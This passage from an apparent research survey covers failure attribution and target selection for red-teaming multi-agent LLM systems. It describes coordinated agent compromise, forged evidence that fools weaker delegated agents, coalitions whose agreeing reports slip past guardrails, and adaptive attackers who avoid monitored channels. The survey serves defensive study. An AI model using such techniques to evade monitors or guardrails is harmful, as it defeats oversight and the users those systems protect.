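Inserted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro and 31.0% of the natural Magentic-One failures in Who&When. Different tasks and run lengths may explain part of this gap, but inserted errors can also leave clues unrelated to their effect.

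Xu and Gao found clues that give away the faulty step in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. In one of them, a simple word-based classifier identified the faulty step in all 311 runs, even though it looked at each step separately and so could not compare it with the rest of the run. GPT-4.1 read the whole log and identified the step in 58.8% of runs. Guo and colleagues also found that a progress record gave away the inserted error in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, and they removed the record before testing.

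#### When a relay looks guilty

A false statement may pass through several agents before it causes harm, and the last agent to repeat it is often the easiest to notice. This misled the single judge in BLAME. The diagnosing doctor was at fault, alone or with others, in 180 of the clinic runs across the three models. The judge gave the exact answer in 3 of them, and usually blamed a later agent or reported no fault. The longer version of POIROT was right in 45 of the same runs.

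BLADE is meant to prevent this mistake, but its flags are much less reliable for natural failures. Of the decisions that BLADE flagged as introducing an error, 59.5% were the decisive step in the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, but only 11.9% were in Who&When. A developer should examine a flagged decision before concluding that the agent caused the failure.

#### When there is more than one culprit

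Choosing the earliest decisive error makes answers easy to score, but it can hide faults that matter for safety. Fixing only the bank's identity agent would leave in place an orchestrator that ignores warnings. The choice can also depend on message order. If two checks had both wrongly approved the request, and either could have stopped it, the one that reported first would get all the blame.

Many runs contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 runs they examined in TRAIL, another benchmark, had several labelled errors, with an average of about four per run. They also searched 596 failed runs from a benchmark of simulated airline and shop assistants for a decisive step, which they defined as the first change to the database that made the goal impossible to reach. Only 11.1% of the failures had one. In most of the others, the assistant stopped before finishing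 the job.

Safety failures may fit this definition better, because a forbidden reset or payment leaves a clear change in the records. But it would point to the bank's account-access agent at step 8, the only agent that changed an account. The three ways of locating the failure therefore lead to three different agents:

| What the investigator looks for | Agent |
|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction prevents the failure | Identity |
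| Last point at which a new decision makes a difference | Main orchestrator |
| First harmful change to the records | Account access |

An investigator should choose a definition of "responsible agent" before looking at the trace. Otherwise two people could agree about everything that happened and still blame different agents. Some failures have no single decisive error because preventing them would take several corrections at once.

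### Using blame to choose new targets

An attribution can help testers decide where to test next, but an agent that was not at fault can still be vulnerable. The bank's device-trust agent made no mistake, yet it is an excellent target because it repeats whatever the device record contains, so anyone who can edit that record can influence the decision. Removing the agent from the target list because it was not at fault would be a serious error.

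For the bank, a tester could turn the failure into three new tests:

- give the identity agent other mismatched details, to see whether the wrong approval happens again;
- send the orchestrator warnings in other kinds of request, to see how often it ignores them;
- alter other records that the checking agents read, to see which ones they accept without question.

A single attribution is weak evidence for changing the whole target list, and patterns across many failures are more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their log-reading methods identified the agent most often responsible for the Magentic-One failures, even though they were poor at explaining individual runs.

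More data will not correct a consistent bias. At the trading firm, the single judge using GPT-OSS 120B blamed the same analyst in 68 of the 85 runs in which something else was at fault. A tester who relied on this judge would keep attacking that analyst, and the judge might then blame the analyst for any new failures as well.

The choice of attacks also affects which agents get blamed for the failures. If most of the earlier tests targeted the identity agent, it will probably appear in most of the explanations, while an agent that nobody has attacked cannot build up a similar record.

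Testers can check an attribution method on their own runs by hiding which agents they compromised and which messages they altered, then counting how often the method identifies the right agents. If it fails this check on the bank's test runs, testers should not use it to choose which of the bank's agents to attack next.

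## Dividing responsibility among several agents

A decisive error can be attributed to one agent. But some failures happen only when several agents make mistakes, and others would have happened even if any one agent had behaved correctly. In both cases, an investigator has to divide responsibility among the agents. The main definitions of shared responsibility come from work on causation in philosophy, law and computer science, where the usual examples are fires, elections and broken bottles.

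Consider a simplified bank in which only the identity agent and the device-trust agent check password resets. Both approve a fraudulent request. The main orchestrator might combine their reports in either of two ways:

- under a strict rule, the reset goes ahead only if both agents approve;
- under a lenient rule, one approval is enough.

### The but-for test

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the standard legal test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Under the strict rule, both approvals pass this test, because a refusal by either agent would have stopped the reset.

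Under the lenient rule, neither approval passes the test. If the identity agent had refused, the device-trust agent's approval would still have let the reset through, and vice versa. The test therefore implies that neither agent caused the reset, although the bank would have been safe if both had refused. This is called overdetermination, which means the outcome had more than one sufficient cause. Replay tools that change one step at a time can miss such failures for the same reason.

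Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, solve the problem by applying the test under altered circumstances. In their definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. In some possible situation, the outcome would have depended on the event. This situation may differ from what happened, but not in a way that interferes with how the event led to the outcome.
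3. The event includes nothing irrelevant. Dropping a match can cause a fire, but "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

In one of their examples, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. Each match is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the other arsonist had stayed at home. Each approval under the lenient rule is likewise a cause because it would have decided the matter if the other agent had refused.

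Halpern later tightened the second condition so that the investigator may hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but may not change them. Under the lenient rule, the two approvals together are then the cause, and each is part of it but not a cause by itself. This version gives different results for the bank's two rules, while under the older one each approval is a cause in both cases.

### Degree of responsibility

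Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn actual causation into a number. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + m),

where m is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event becomes decisive. If it is not a cause, the degree is zero. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

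For the bank, the degree can be compared with the Shapley value, which here averages how much each agent's approval adds to the chance of a reset:

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that pass the but-for test | Both | Neither |
| Other changes needed (m) | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, each | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share, each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley method credits each agent with the change its approval makes, averaged over every order in which the agents could approve. With two agents, the second approval gets all the credit under the strict rule, which requires both approvals, while the first gets it all under the lenient rule, which requires only one. Each agent comes first in half of the possible orders, so each agent's Shapley share is one half under both rules.

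The Shapley value divides one failure into shares that add up to 1. The degrees have no fixed total, and add up to 2 under the strict rule and 1 under the lenient rule. The degrees are more useful for planning a repair, because a degree of 1 means that fixing either agent would have prevented this reset, while a degree of 1/2 means that the bank would have had to fix both. The Shapley shares don't show this difference, but the interaction index does, because it is 1 under the strict rule and −1 under the lenient rule.

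An agent's degree of responsibility for the same approval also depends on what the other agents did. Suppose all six of the bank's checking agents vote on a reset, which needs four approvals. If all six approve, two others would have to refuse before any one vote could change the outcome, so each agent has a degree of 1/3 and a Shapley share of 1/6. If only four approve, each approver has a degree of 1 and a share of 1/4, and the two objectors have zero on both measures.

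People seem to judge groups in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which players worked in groups. The degree of responsibility predicted more accurately than a simple counterfactual model how participants divided responsibility.

### An order that arrived too late

Sometimes two agents make the same mistake but only one mistake takes effect, which philosophers call preemption. Halpern and Pearl use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

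Suppose the bank has a backup orchestrator, and both orchestrators order the same fraudulent reset. The account-access agent carries out the main orchestrator's order and discards the backup's as a duplicate. Neither order passes the but-for test, but only the main orchestrator's order led to the reset.

An investigator needs detailed enough records to tell them apart. If the log shows only two orders and a reset, the orders look the same and each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also shows that the account-access agent carried out the main orchestrator's order, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the backup's order had no effect. Without the main orchestrator's order, there would then have been no reset, so that order gets a degree of 1 and the backup's gets 0.

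Chockler and Halpern point out that this reasoning relies on a rather strange situation. In the bank example, the account-access agent would ignore the backup's order even though it was the only order given. If the investigator excludes such situations, the main orchestrator's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2, while the backup's stays at zero.

Shapley values calculated only from whether a reset happens would give each orchestrator 1/2, since either one's order alone would have caused it. This split misdescribes what happened, but it is a useful warning because the backup orchestrator made the same bad decision, and its order may arrive first next time.

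### An agent that stayed silent

An agent can also contribute to a failure by doing nothing. In another example from Halpern and Pearl, a doctor forgets to treat a patient, who is still ill the next day. The omission is a cause because treatment would have cured the patient. But if the hospital has 99 other doctors who could have given the medicine, their inaction is also a cause by the same test. Halpern and Pearl avoid this result by leaving the other doctors out of the model. This is reasonable, but it depends on the investigator's choice of whom to include.

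The bank has the same problem. Suppose the activity agent sees suspicious recovery attempts but sends no warning, and a warning from any agent would have stopped the reset. The activity agent's silence has a degree of 1, and so does the silence of the cards agent and the profile agent if they could have sent a warning. To narrow the list, the investigator needs to know which agents had a duty to object.

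Judges that read logs often miss omissions, perhaps because an omission leaves no message in the log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) simulated accidents in which a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to halt. Every command in the log followed the rules. Language-model judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the party that had failed to give the order.

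Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the failed runs in Who&When, the benchmark described earlier, an agent with a checking or supervising role said nothing during the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. They inferred these roles from the agents' names, so the figure doesn't prove that the agents could have noticed the error. It does suggest that naming one culprit per run leaves out many agents worth examining.

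### Choosing a baseline

Judging what an agent contributed requires comparing its behaviour with something else it might have done, called the baseline. So far, the baseline for a bad approval has been a refusal, but other baselines are possible and give different shares of responsibility.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) measures what a group of agents contributed to a harm by keeping that group's behaviour as it was and assuming that all the other agents do whatever makes the harm least likely. It then calculates Shapley values from the resulting chance of harm.

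In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop 20% of the time. Car 2 would have failed to stop 60% of the time. The chance of a crash is:

| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.60 |
| Car 2 only | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 |

The shares are

car 1: ½(0.60 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.20) = 0.64

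car 2: ½(0.20 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.60) = 0.24.

Both cars made the same choice, but car 1 has the larger share of responsibility because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for it.

#### Comparing each action with a safe one

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied simulated economies, financial markets and social networks where language-model agents sometimes produced extreme events such as soaring inflation or a market crash. They gave every action by every agent its own Shapley value, using safe actions chosen by experts as the baseline, then added up the values by agent, time step and type of behaviour. Some actions had negative values because they made the event less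 likely.

To test a set of actions, Tang and colleagues kept those actions as recorded, replaced all the others with safe ones and reran the simulation. A run with 4 agents and 5 time steps has 20 actions, which can form more than a million sets. They estimated the values from 1,000 random samples, and in tests of this size the estimates were usually almost identical to the exact values.

The agents don't make new decisions in these reruns. This works reasonably well in a market, where each trade affects prices directly. In the bank, it would assign all the responsibility to the account-access agent, because the recorded reset would still go ahead even if the tester corrected every earlier report. To find out how one agent influenced another, a tester has to let the later agents respond to the changes.

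#### Three baselines for the bank

Suppose the bank uses the strict rule and an attacker has falsified its record of the customer's devices. With the same evidence, the identity agent would wrongly approve the request in 20% of new attempts. The device-trust agent would approve it every time, because the record looks genuine. The Shapley shares depend heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Identity | Device trust | Total |
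|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that always refuses fraudulent requests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The same agent trying again with the same evidence | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No report, if the orchestrator treats silence as consent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect agent is a good baseline for deciding where a better check would help. The device-trust agent's share of 0.50 means a check that detected the false record could have stopped the reset. Repeating the attempt is better for finding an agent that behaved unusually, and it shows that the device-trust agent did not. Removing the reports makes both agents look harmless, but only because the orchestrator approves unchecked requests.

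Changing one agent's baseline can also change another agent's share, even if the other agent does nothing different. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and all the fish die. Suppose 80 kilograms is enough to kill them. If the baseline for each company is dumping nothing, A gets a Shapley share of 1 and B gets zero. But if A had a permit for 30 kilograms and the investigator uses that as A's baseline, those 30 kilograms plus B's 60 would have been enough to kill the fish, so each company gets 1/2.

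### Audita

Du and Chen combine several of these ideas in Audita, a system for investigating failures among AI agents and robots. Agents sign their messages and list the earlier messages they acted on, so that later changes to the record can be detected. After a failure, Audita removes any command whose effect never reached the outcome, to handle preemption. It calculates degrees of responsibility for the remaining messages and for any required messages that are missing, then reruns the system to check each cause it finds.

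The final report has four parts, taken from the law of negligence:

- **Duty:** what the agent was supposed to do.
- **Breach:** whether it failed to do so.
- **Causation:** whether the failure made a difference.
- **Harm:** what the outcome cost.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. They compared the reported responsibility of each agent with the true values and added up the differences:

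| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

Audita's error is roughly a third of the judge's, but its advantage over Shapley values is much smaller. With the smallest of the three language models tested, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 compared with 0.111).

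The comparison also favours Audita because Du and Chen defined the true values using duties and degrees of responsibility, the same concepts Audita uses. Some of the errors counted against the other methods may come from a different definition of responsibility. Without its list of duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so a tester whose agents have no clearly written duties should not expect the threefold improvement.

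In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility because the solver made an error and the aggregator failed to catch it. This partly reflects the team's design, since the aggregator was responsible for combining the answers in a way that would have stopped most errors.

#### CulpaBench

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents based on 42 public accident records. It includes cases of overdetermination, preemption, omissions and chains of delegation. Averaged over five types of incident, the error was zero for Audita, 0.30 to 0.34 for language-model judges and 0.45 for Shapley values. The benchmark's answers follow from the same theory of causation that Audita applies, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program applies the theory correctly.

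A more informative test used 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita blamed no one, while the judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. A tester can easily run a similar check on any attribution method.

Two kinds of incident in CulpaBench had identical message records. In one, either of two commands was enough to cause the accident, while in the other, a safety lock had stopped one of the commands from taking effect. A method that uses only the messages must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. To tell such cases apart, the bank would have to record what each tool did as well as what the agents wrote.

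Audita needs a system that it can rerun. On the fixed logs in Who&When, a simplified version identified the right agent in 40.8% of runs, while judges using the same language model scored between 41% and 51%. The exact calculation also takes longer as the number of events that could have contributed to the failure grows, from about one second with 8 events to about a minute with 14.

### When the harm belongs to the group

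The causes of a failure can be spread so widely across agents that no single agent's share seems to mean much. Reid and colleagues note that the behaviour of complex systems increasingly depends on how agents interact rather than on any one agent, and that some failures come from interactions that no single organisation's controls can cover. Assigning part of the harm to each agent may then be misleading, because the problem lies in how the agents work together.

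*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a hundred fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, decides that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too. Each is right about the others and could have changed almost nothing alone, yet the group is clearly to blame.

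The degree of responsibility also makes each fisherman's part look small. If all 100 overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one fisherman's choice became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/91.

Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the blame of the whole group:

group blame = fall in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost)/N.

For a group, the fall in the chance of harm is the reduction its members could have achieved by coordinating, and the extra cost is the cost of that coordination. The larger N is, the less the cost reduces the blame. Suppose coordination would have reduced the chance of losing the fish from 1 to 0.1, at a cost of 20, with N = 100. The group's blame is then 0.9 × (1 − 20/100) = 0.72. If the fishermen had no common language and coordination was nearly impossible, the group's blame would be close to zero.

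The Shapley value is then used to divide the group's blame among the fishermen. If all hundred are alike, each gets 0.0072. Such a small share is little help in judging any one fisherman, but the equal shares are still useful for deciding what to repair. They show that persuading one person would achieve nothing and that the lake needs a common limit on catches. The same would apply to a hundred customer-service agents that each grant refunds within their own limits and together use up the bank's refund fund. The bank should add a shared limit instead of retraining one agent.

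A few agents may cause most of a failure that involves many. Tang and colleagues found that a small group of agents usually drove the extreme events in their simulations, which makes restricting those agents a sensible repair. A tester can therefore calculate each agent's share of responsibility first, and treat the harm as a group problem if the shares are small and evenly spread. In the simulated economies, most of the risk had often built up before 40% of the run was over, long before the event, while in the social networks it appeared almost immediately before the event.

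There is some evidence that dividing responsibility leads to better repairs. When Du and Chen could make only one change to their simulated robot system, a repair based on Audita's findings prevented 2.4 times as much harm as a random one. But Audita handles only failures that happen at a definite moment, which excludes harm that accumulates without crossing a threshold. It would cover the refund case, because the fund runs out at a particular time, but not a gradual decline in the quality of the bank's decisions.

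### Influence, fault and human accountability

An agent can cause harm without being at fault. Du and Chen showed this with a compromised agent that misbehaved only after an innocent agent sent a certain message. The message was a cause of the harm, because the harm would not have happened without it. This raised the innocent agent's degree of responsibility to 1 in all 600 simulated incidents. Audita never found the innocent agent at fault, because that agent had not broken any of its own duties.

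Fault depends on the standard of duty as well as on the facts. When Du and Chen kept the events the same and changed only the standard, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. An investigator should therefore state the standard along with the finding.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given the information it had before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. An investigator can also assess blame using what the agent should have known, as a court might when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug without first checking the patient's blood pressure.

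These distinctions give a fuller account of the earlier failure in which the bank's device record was false. Suppose a refusal by the identity agent, the device-trust agent or the orchestrator would have stopped the reset:

| Agent | Did it make a difference? | Was it at fault? | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes, it misreported the phone number | The team that maintains the agent |
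| Device trust | Yes | No, unless it had a duty to question the record | Whoever controls the device records |
| Activity | No, the orchestrator ignored its warning | No | No one |
| Main orchestrator | Yes | Only if one warning should have stopped the reset | Whoever wrote the approval rules |

The last column can't come from a formula. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave moral responsibility out of their definitions, and Mu and Najib don't try to formalise it. Du and Chen intend Audita's findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, which would still have to decide who is legally liable. A bank can be accountable for giving its agents bad instructions, even if all the agents followed them.

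## How the choice of targets changes what testing finds

Two testers can attack the same system with the same compromise budget and report very different attack success rates (ASRs). They may have chosen different agents, but one of them may also have written better attacks or tried more often. To find out how much the choice of targets matters, a tester has to change only the targets, which few published experiments do.

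### MASTRIKE and four earlier methods

Xu and colleagues compared MASTRIKE, their Shapley-based method, with four earlier methods on the simulated bank, software company and sales system. Each method could compromise two agents, and the earlier ones mostly chose agents by role. These are the average ASRs over ten categories of harm:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
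| MASTRIKE | 61.8% | 55.6% | 51.0% |
| AutoTransform | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| TAMAS | 0% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| GCA | 0% | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| AiTM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some results differ from the averages. With Gemini, AutoTransform succeeded in 73.3% of attempts to bypass production safeguards at the software company, compared with 100% for MASTRIKE. It did slightly better than MASTRIKE at making the sales system violate customers' privacy or consent (12.5% compared with 10.0%).

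AiTM's zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Xu and colleagues tuned the AiTM and MASTRIKE attacks on Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other two models, but ran the remaining three methods directly on each model. AiTM never worked on Opus, so its zeros on the other two models show only that attacks that had failed on Opus also failed there.

Newer models have since replaced all three. Anthropic alone has released several, including Mythos 5.1, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on them.

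### How much of the gap comes from choosing agents

MASTRIKE also differs from the earlier methods in how it attacks. One language model writes the manipulations for both agents together so that the agents' reports agree, and it can combine altered prompts, tools and records. If the attack fails, the model identifies what blocked it and revises the manipulations, for up to three attempts in total.

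Revision probably explains little of the gap, at least in the bank. With Opus 4.7, MASTRIKE succeeded there in 152 of 200 malicious cases. If every success came on the first attempt and every failed case used all three, the average would be

(152 × 1 + 48 × 3)/200 = 1.48 runs per case.

Xu and colleagues report an average of exactly 1.48 runs. Any success on a later attempt would have raised that average, so revising the attacks seems not to have turned any failures into successes. AiTM also revised its attacks but never succeeded, so its average should be 3. The reported figure is 2.94, so the run counts may not match the success rates perfectly.

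Coordination is harder to rule out as a cause of MASTRIKE's higher score. AutoTransform also uses a language model to rewrite agents' profiles, but without joint planning, and it scored 1.0% on Opus 4.7, compared with MASTRIKE's 61.8%. That gap combines the effect of choosing better agents with the effect of making their reports agree. Zhu and colleagues separate the two effects for teams trained by reinforcement learning, and find that planning the compromised agents' actions together can do more harm than planning each agent's actions alone, even when the same agents are compromised.

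*MASTRIKE* never tests the full attack with only the choice of agents changed. Xu and colleagues compared many coalitions of agents under one kind of manipulation when they measured Shapley values, and they concluded that the choice of pair was critical. But in those runs they overwrote the agents' outputs directly, which is easier than manipulating the agents themselves.

The missing experiment would be fairly small in the bank. A tester could choose pairs by Shapley score, by role or at random, and write the attacks jointly or separately. Running each of the six combinations once on all 200 cases would take 1,200 runs.

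### Changing only the channels

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on their simulated returns desk. They altered two, three or five channels at once, with the same malicious objective each time. They took the channels from the top of MESA's ranking, from the bottom, or at random. These are the average ASRs across five models and eight topologies:

| Channels altered | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
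|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 35% | about 26% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% | about 28% |
| 5 | 47% | 50% | 42% |

Attacking the two top-ranked channels gave an attack success rate 13 percentage points higher than attacking two chosen at random. A tester who picked the two lowest-ranked channels would have found about half as many failures as one who picked the top two.

This effect is much smaller than the gap between MASTRIKE and the earlier methods, but the two come from systems too different for a tester to subtract one effect from the other. Selection may well matter more in the bank, where an attack has to get past several checks. If only one of the bank's 15 pairs of checking agents could get a reset through, a tester who picked a pair at random would miss it 14 times out of 15.

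The ranking's advantage disappeared when the tester could attack five channels. The chain has only four channels and the ring has five, so every selection method attacks all of them. In larger systems, attacking more channels also makes a random choice more likely to include the most critical one. In the eight-channel hub, that chance rises from 25% with two channels to 62.5% with five. Careful selection is therefore most useful when the tester can attack only a small part of the system.

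### Changing only the agent

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, measured the effect of position in two teams of four agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They swapped one agent's model for a version that rarely refuses harmful requests, but kept the agent's role and instructions. The ASR is the share of 159 harmful requests to which the team gave a harmful final answer:

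| Agent in the chain | ASR | Agent in the hierarchy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | None | 19.5% |
| Solver (first) | 42.8% | Analyser 1 | 27.0% |
| Verifier | 19.5% | Analyser 2 | 22.6% |
| Corrector | 20.8% | Analyser 3 | 25.8% |
| Decider (last) | 18.9% | Synthesiser (last) | 52.8% |

The most damaging agent to compromise was the solver in the chain, which comes first, and the synthesiser in the hierarchy, which comes last. A tester who always attacked the agent that writes the final answer would have found the hierarchy's weak point but concluded that the chain was hardly affected. Compromising the solver alone did about as much damage as compromising the chain's other three agents together, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 40.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order of the less damaging agents could easily change, but the solver and the synthesiser were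 clearly more damaging than the rest.

Compromising one agent at random gives an average attack success rate of 25.5% in the chain and 32.1% in the hierarchy. Both are well below the worst cases, which an average over random targets would have hidden. Some evaluations report such averages. For example, *AutoRAS* (2026) tests robustness by attacking a randomly chosen half of the agents.

The difference can be extreme if an attack needs a particular pair of agents. Suppose a fraudulent reset at the bank succeeds whenever both the identity and device-trust agents are compromised, and never otherwise. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six checking agents, 4 include that pair, so a test that attacks three at random would measure an ASR of 20%. An attacker who knew which two to choose would succeed every time.

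### Changing which agent reads the evidence

A newer test suggests the choice of target still matters with stronger models. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two popular coding products, Claude Code and Codex, in which an orchestrator can hand work to a cheaper agent. They planted forged material among a set of files and asked 180 questions about invented facts. They counted a failure when the system gave the forged answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

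The files stayed the same, but either the orchestrator or the weaker agent read them. The orchestrators were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol:

| Product | Forged material | Orchestrator reads | Weaker agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A false annotation | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Claude Code | Five documents | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Codex | A false annotation | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
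| Codex | Repeated false sources | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code | A correction without signs of forgery | 175 of 180 | 173 of 180 |

A tester who gave the five documents only to the orchestrator would have reported an attack success rate of 0.6%, but the same system failed 41.7% of the time when the orchestrator delegated the reading. Delegation alone did not cause the failures. With the false annotation, the system failed at most once in 180 runs when the second agent was as strong as the orchestrator, and it never failed when the files contained no forgery.

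Wang and Mannby could partly see what went wrong in Claude Code. When the orchestrator opened the five documents itself, it noticed in every run that the forgery lacked a proper source. The weaker agent's summary included that warning in only 96 of 180 runs. The system failed in 21 of those 96 runs and in 54 of the other 84, so a missing warning may explain many of the failures, but not all.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each orchestrator wrote its own instructions for the second agent, so that agent might have received a slightly different question. Wang and Mannby also forced the orchestrators to delegate, so their results do not show how often these products would delegate in ordinary use.

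In the last two rows of the table, the choice of target made no difference. The repeated sources fooled neither reader in Codex, and the correction without signs of forgery fooled both in Claude Code. The choice mattered only for forgeries that the stronger model could recognise and the weaker one often missed. A tester who compares targets with a very weak or very strong attack may wrongly conclude that they are all equally vulnerable.

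### Better attacks and more attempts

Testers can also raise the ASR a great deal without changing the target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows this with a single agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now a very old model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks written for that model succeeded 81%. In a separate test on five malicious tasks, the average ASR rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

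Two studies from October 2026 each found a smaller part of the same effect. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply for almost every type of agent when the attack generator could no longer draw on strategies that had worked before. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the target agent helps diagnose why an attack failed. Withholding the target's earlier reasoning from that diagnosis lowered the ASR by 6 to 17 percentage points.

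These figures can't show whether selection matters more than the quality of the attack, because the studies count different events as success. Yang and colleagues found the same problem when they reviewed 44 evaluations of multi-agent security. Thirteen of the evaluations calculated an attack success rate, but they used different definitions of success and units, such as agents, messages or whole runs. Yang and colleagues recommend paired tests that change one factor and keep the definition of failure the same.

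### Larger coalitions can do worse

Compromising more agents does not always make an attack more successful. In tests on Opus 4.7, Xu and colleagues found that MASTRIKE's attack success rate rose steadily as it compromised more agents, while the rates of earlier methods rose little and sometimes fell. Under the earlier methods, the compromised agents gave conflicting reports, which the system detected when it compared them.

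Suppose a tester compromises the bank's identity and device-trust agents, and both report that a customer is using a familiar phone. If the tester also compromises the activity agent and it reports a login from a new laptop, the orchestrator has a new reason to refuse. The tester could avoid this by leaving the activity agent alone or by making its report agree with the others. The fall in attack success rate for the earlier methods may therefore come from poor coordination as much as from poor selection.

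The results for channels show a similar limit. Altering five of MESA's top-ranked channels was no more effective than altering two, with attack success rates of 47% and 48%, respectively.

An attacker who can compromise up to four agents may choose to compromise only two. If a test finds an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% with two compromised agents and 20% with four, the system is no safer against the stronger attacker. The tester should try coalitions of every size up to the attacker's budget, k, and report the highest ASR and the coalition that produced it.

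### Guardrails that miss some coalitions

The choice of coalition also affects how well a defence appears to work. Xu and colleagues tested several guardrails, from the software company Salesforce, that examine the record of a run and flag unsafe behaviour. The records came from three coordinated attacks on the simulated sales system and contained more than 1,000 conversational turns.

Some guardrails were twice as accurate at detecting attacks by one coalition as by another, so a company that tested its guardrail against only one coalition could greatly overestimate or underestimate the guardrail's accuracy. Accuracy also differed by 15% between categories of harm.

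Xu and colleagues think the attacks are hard to detect partly because the compromised agents agree with each other. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, and the guardrail has no contradiction to detect. They also found that detecting more attacks meant flagging more legitimate runs.

A twofold difference could mean 80% compared with 40%, or 10% compared with 5%, so it doesn't show how good the guardrails were overall. The guardrails were also tested on finished runs, and might perform differently if they had to stop an attack in progress.

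### When the attacker knows what is protected

Li and colleagues used MESA's ranking to decide which channels to monitor. Their detector checks whether a message fits the other evidence available to the receiver, and replaces suspicious messages with a neutral placeholder. Monitoring the top 20% of channels prevented 32.2% of attacks, almost as many as monitoring every channel (34.0%). Monitoring a random 20% prevented 14.0%.

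But an attacker who knows which channels are always monitored can avoid them. In a further test, the defender protected two channels and the attacker altered three. The ASR was 9.2% when the attacker knew only the ranking and altered the top three channels, two of which were protected. It was 58.3% when the attacker also knew which channels were protected and altered the three best unprotected ones. The system, the defence and the attacker's budget were the same, so the 49-percentage-point difference comes from the choice of targets.

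Li and colleagues then let the defender choose the protected channels at random before each run. The adaptive attacker knew the rule for choosing them but not the result:

| Protected channels | Attacker who knows the ranking | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Any two | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Two of the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two of the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |

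Protecting two channels drawn from the top four worked best against the adaptive attacker, though it gave up a little protection against the other one. It can't protect fully, because an attacker who alters three of those four channels will always hit at least one unprotected channel, and 1.5 on average.

These averages cover only two small models and the chain, ring and hub topologies, which have few alternative routes. In another test, even an attacker who knew the fixed list had an ASR of only about 14% in the hybrid topology and 7% in the mesh.

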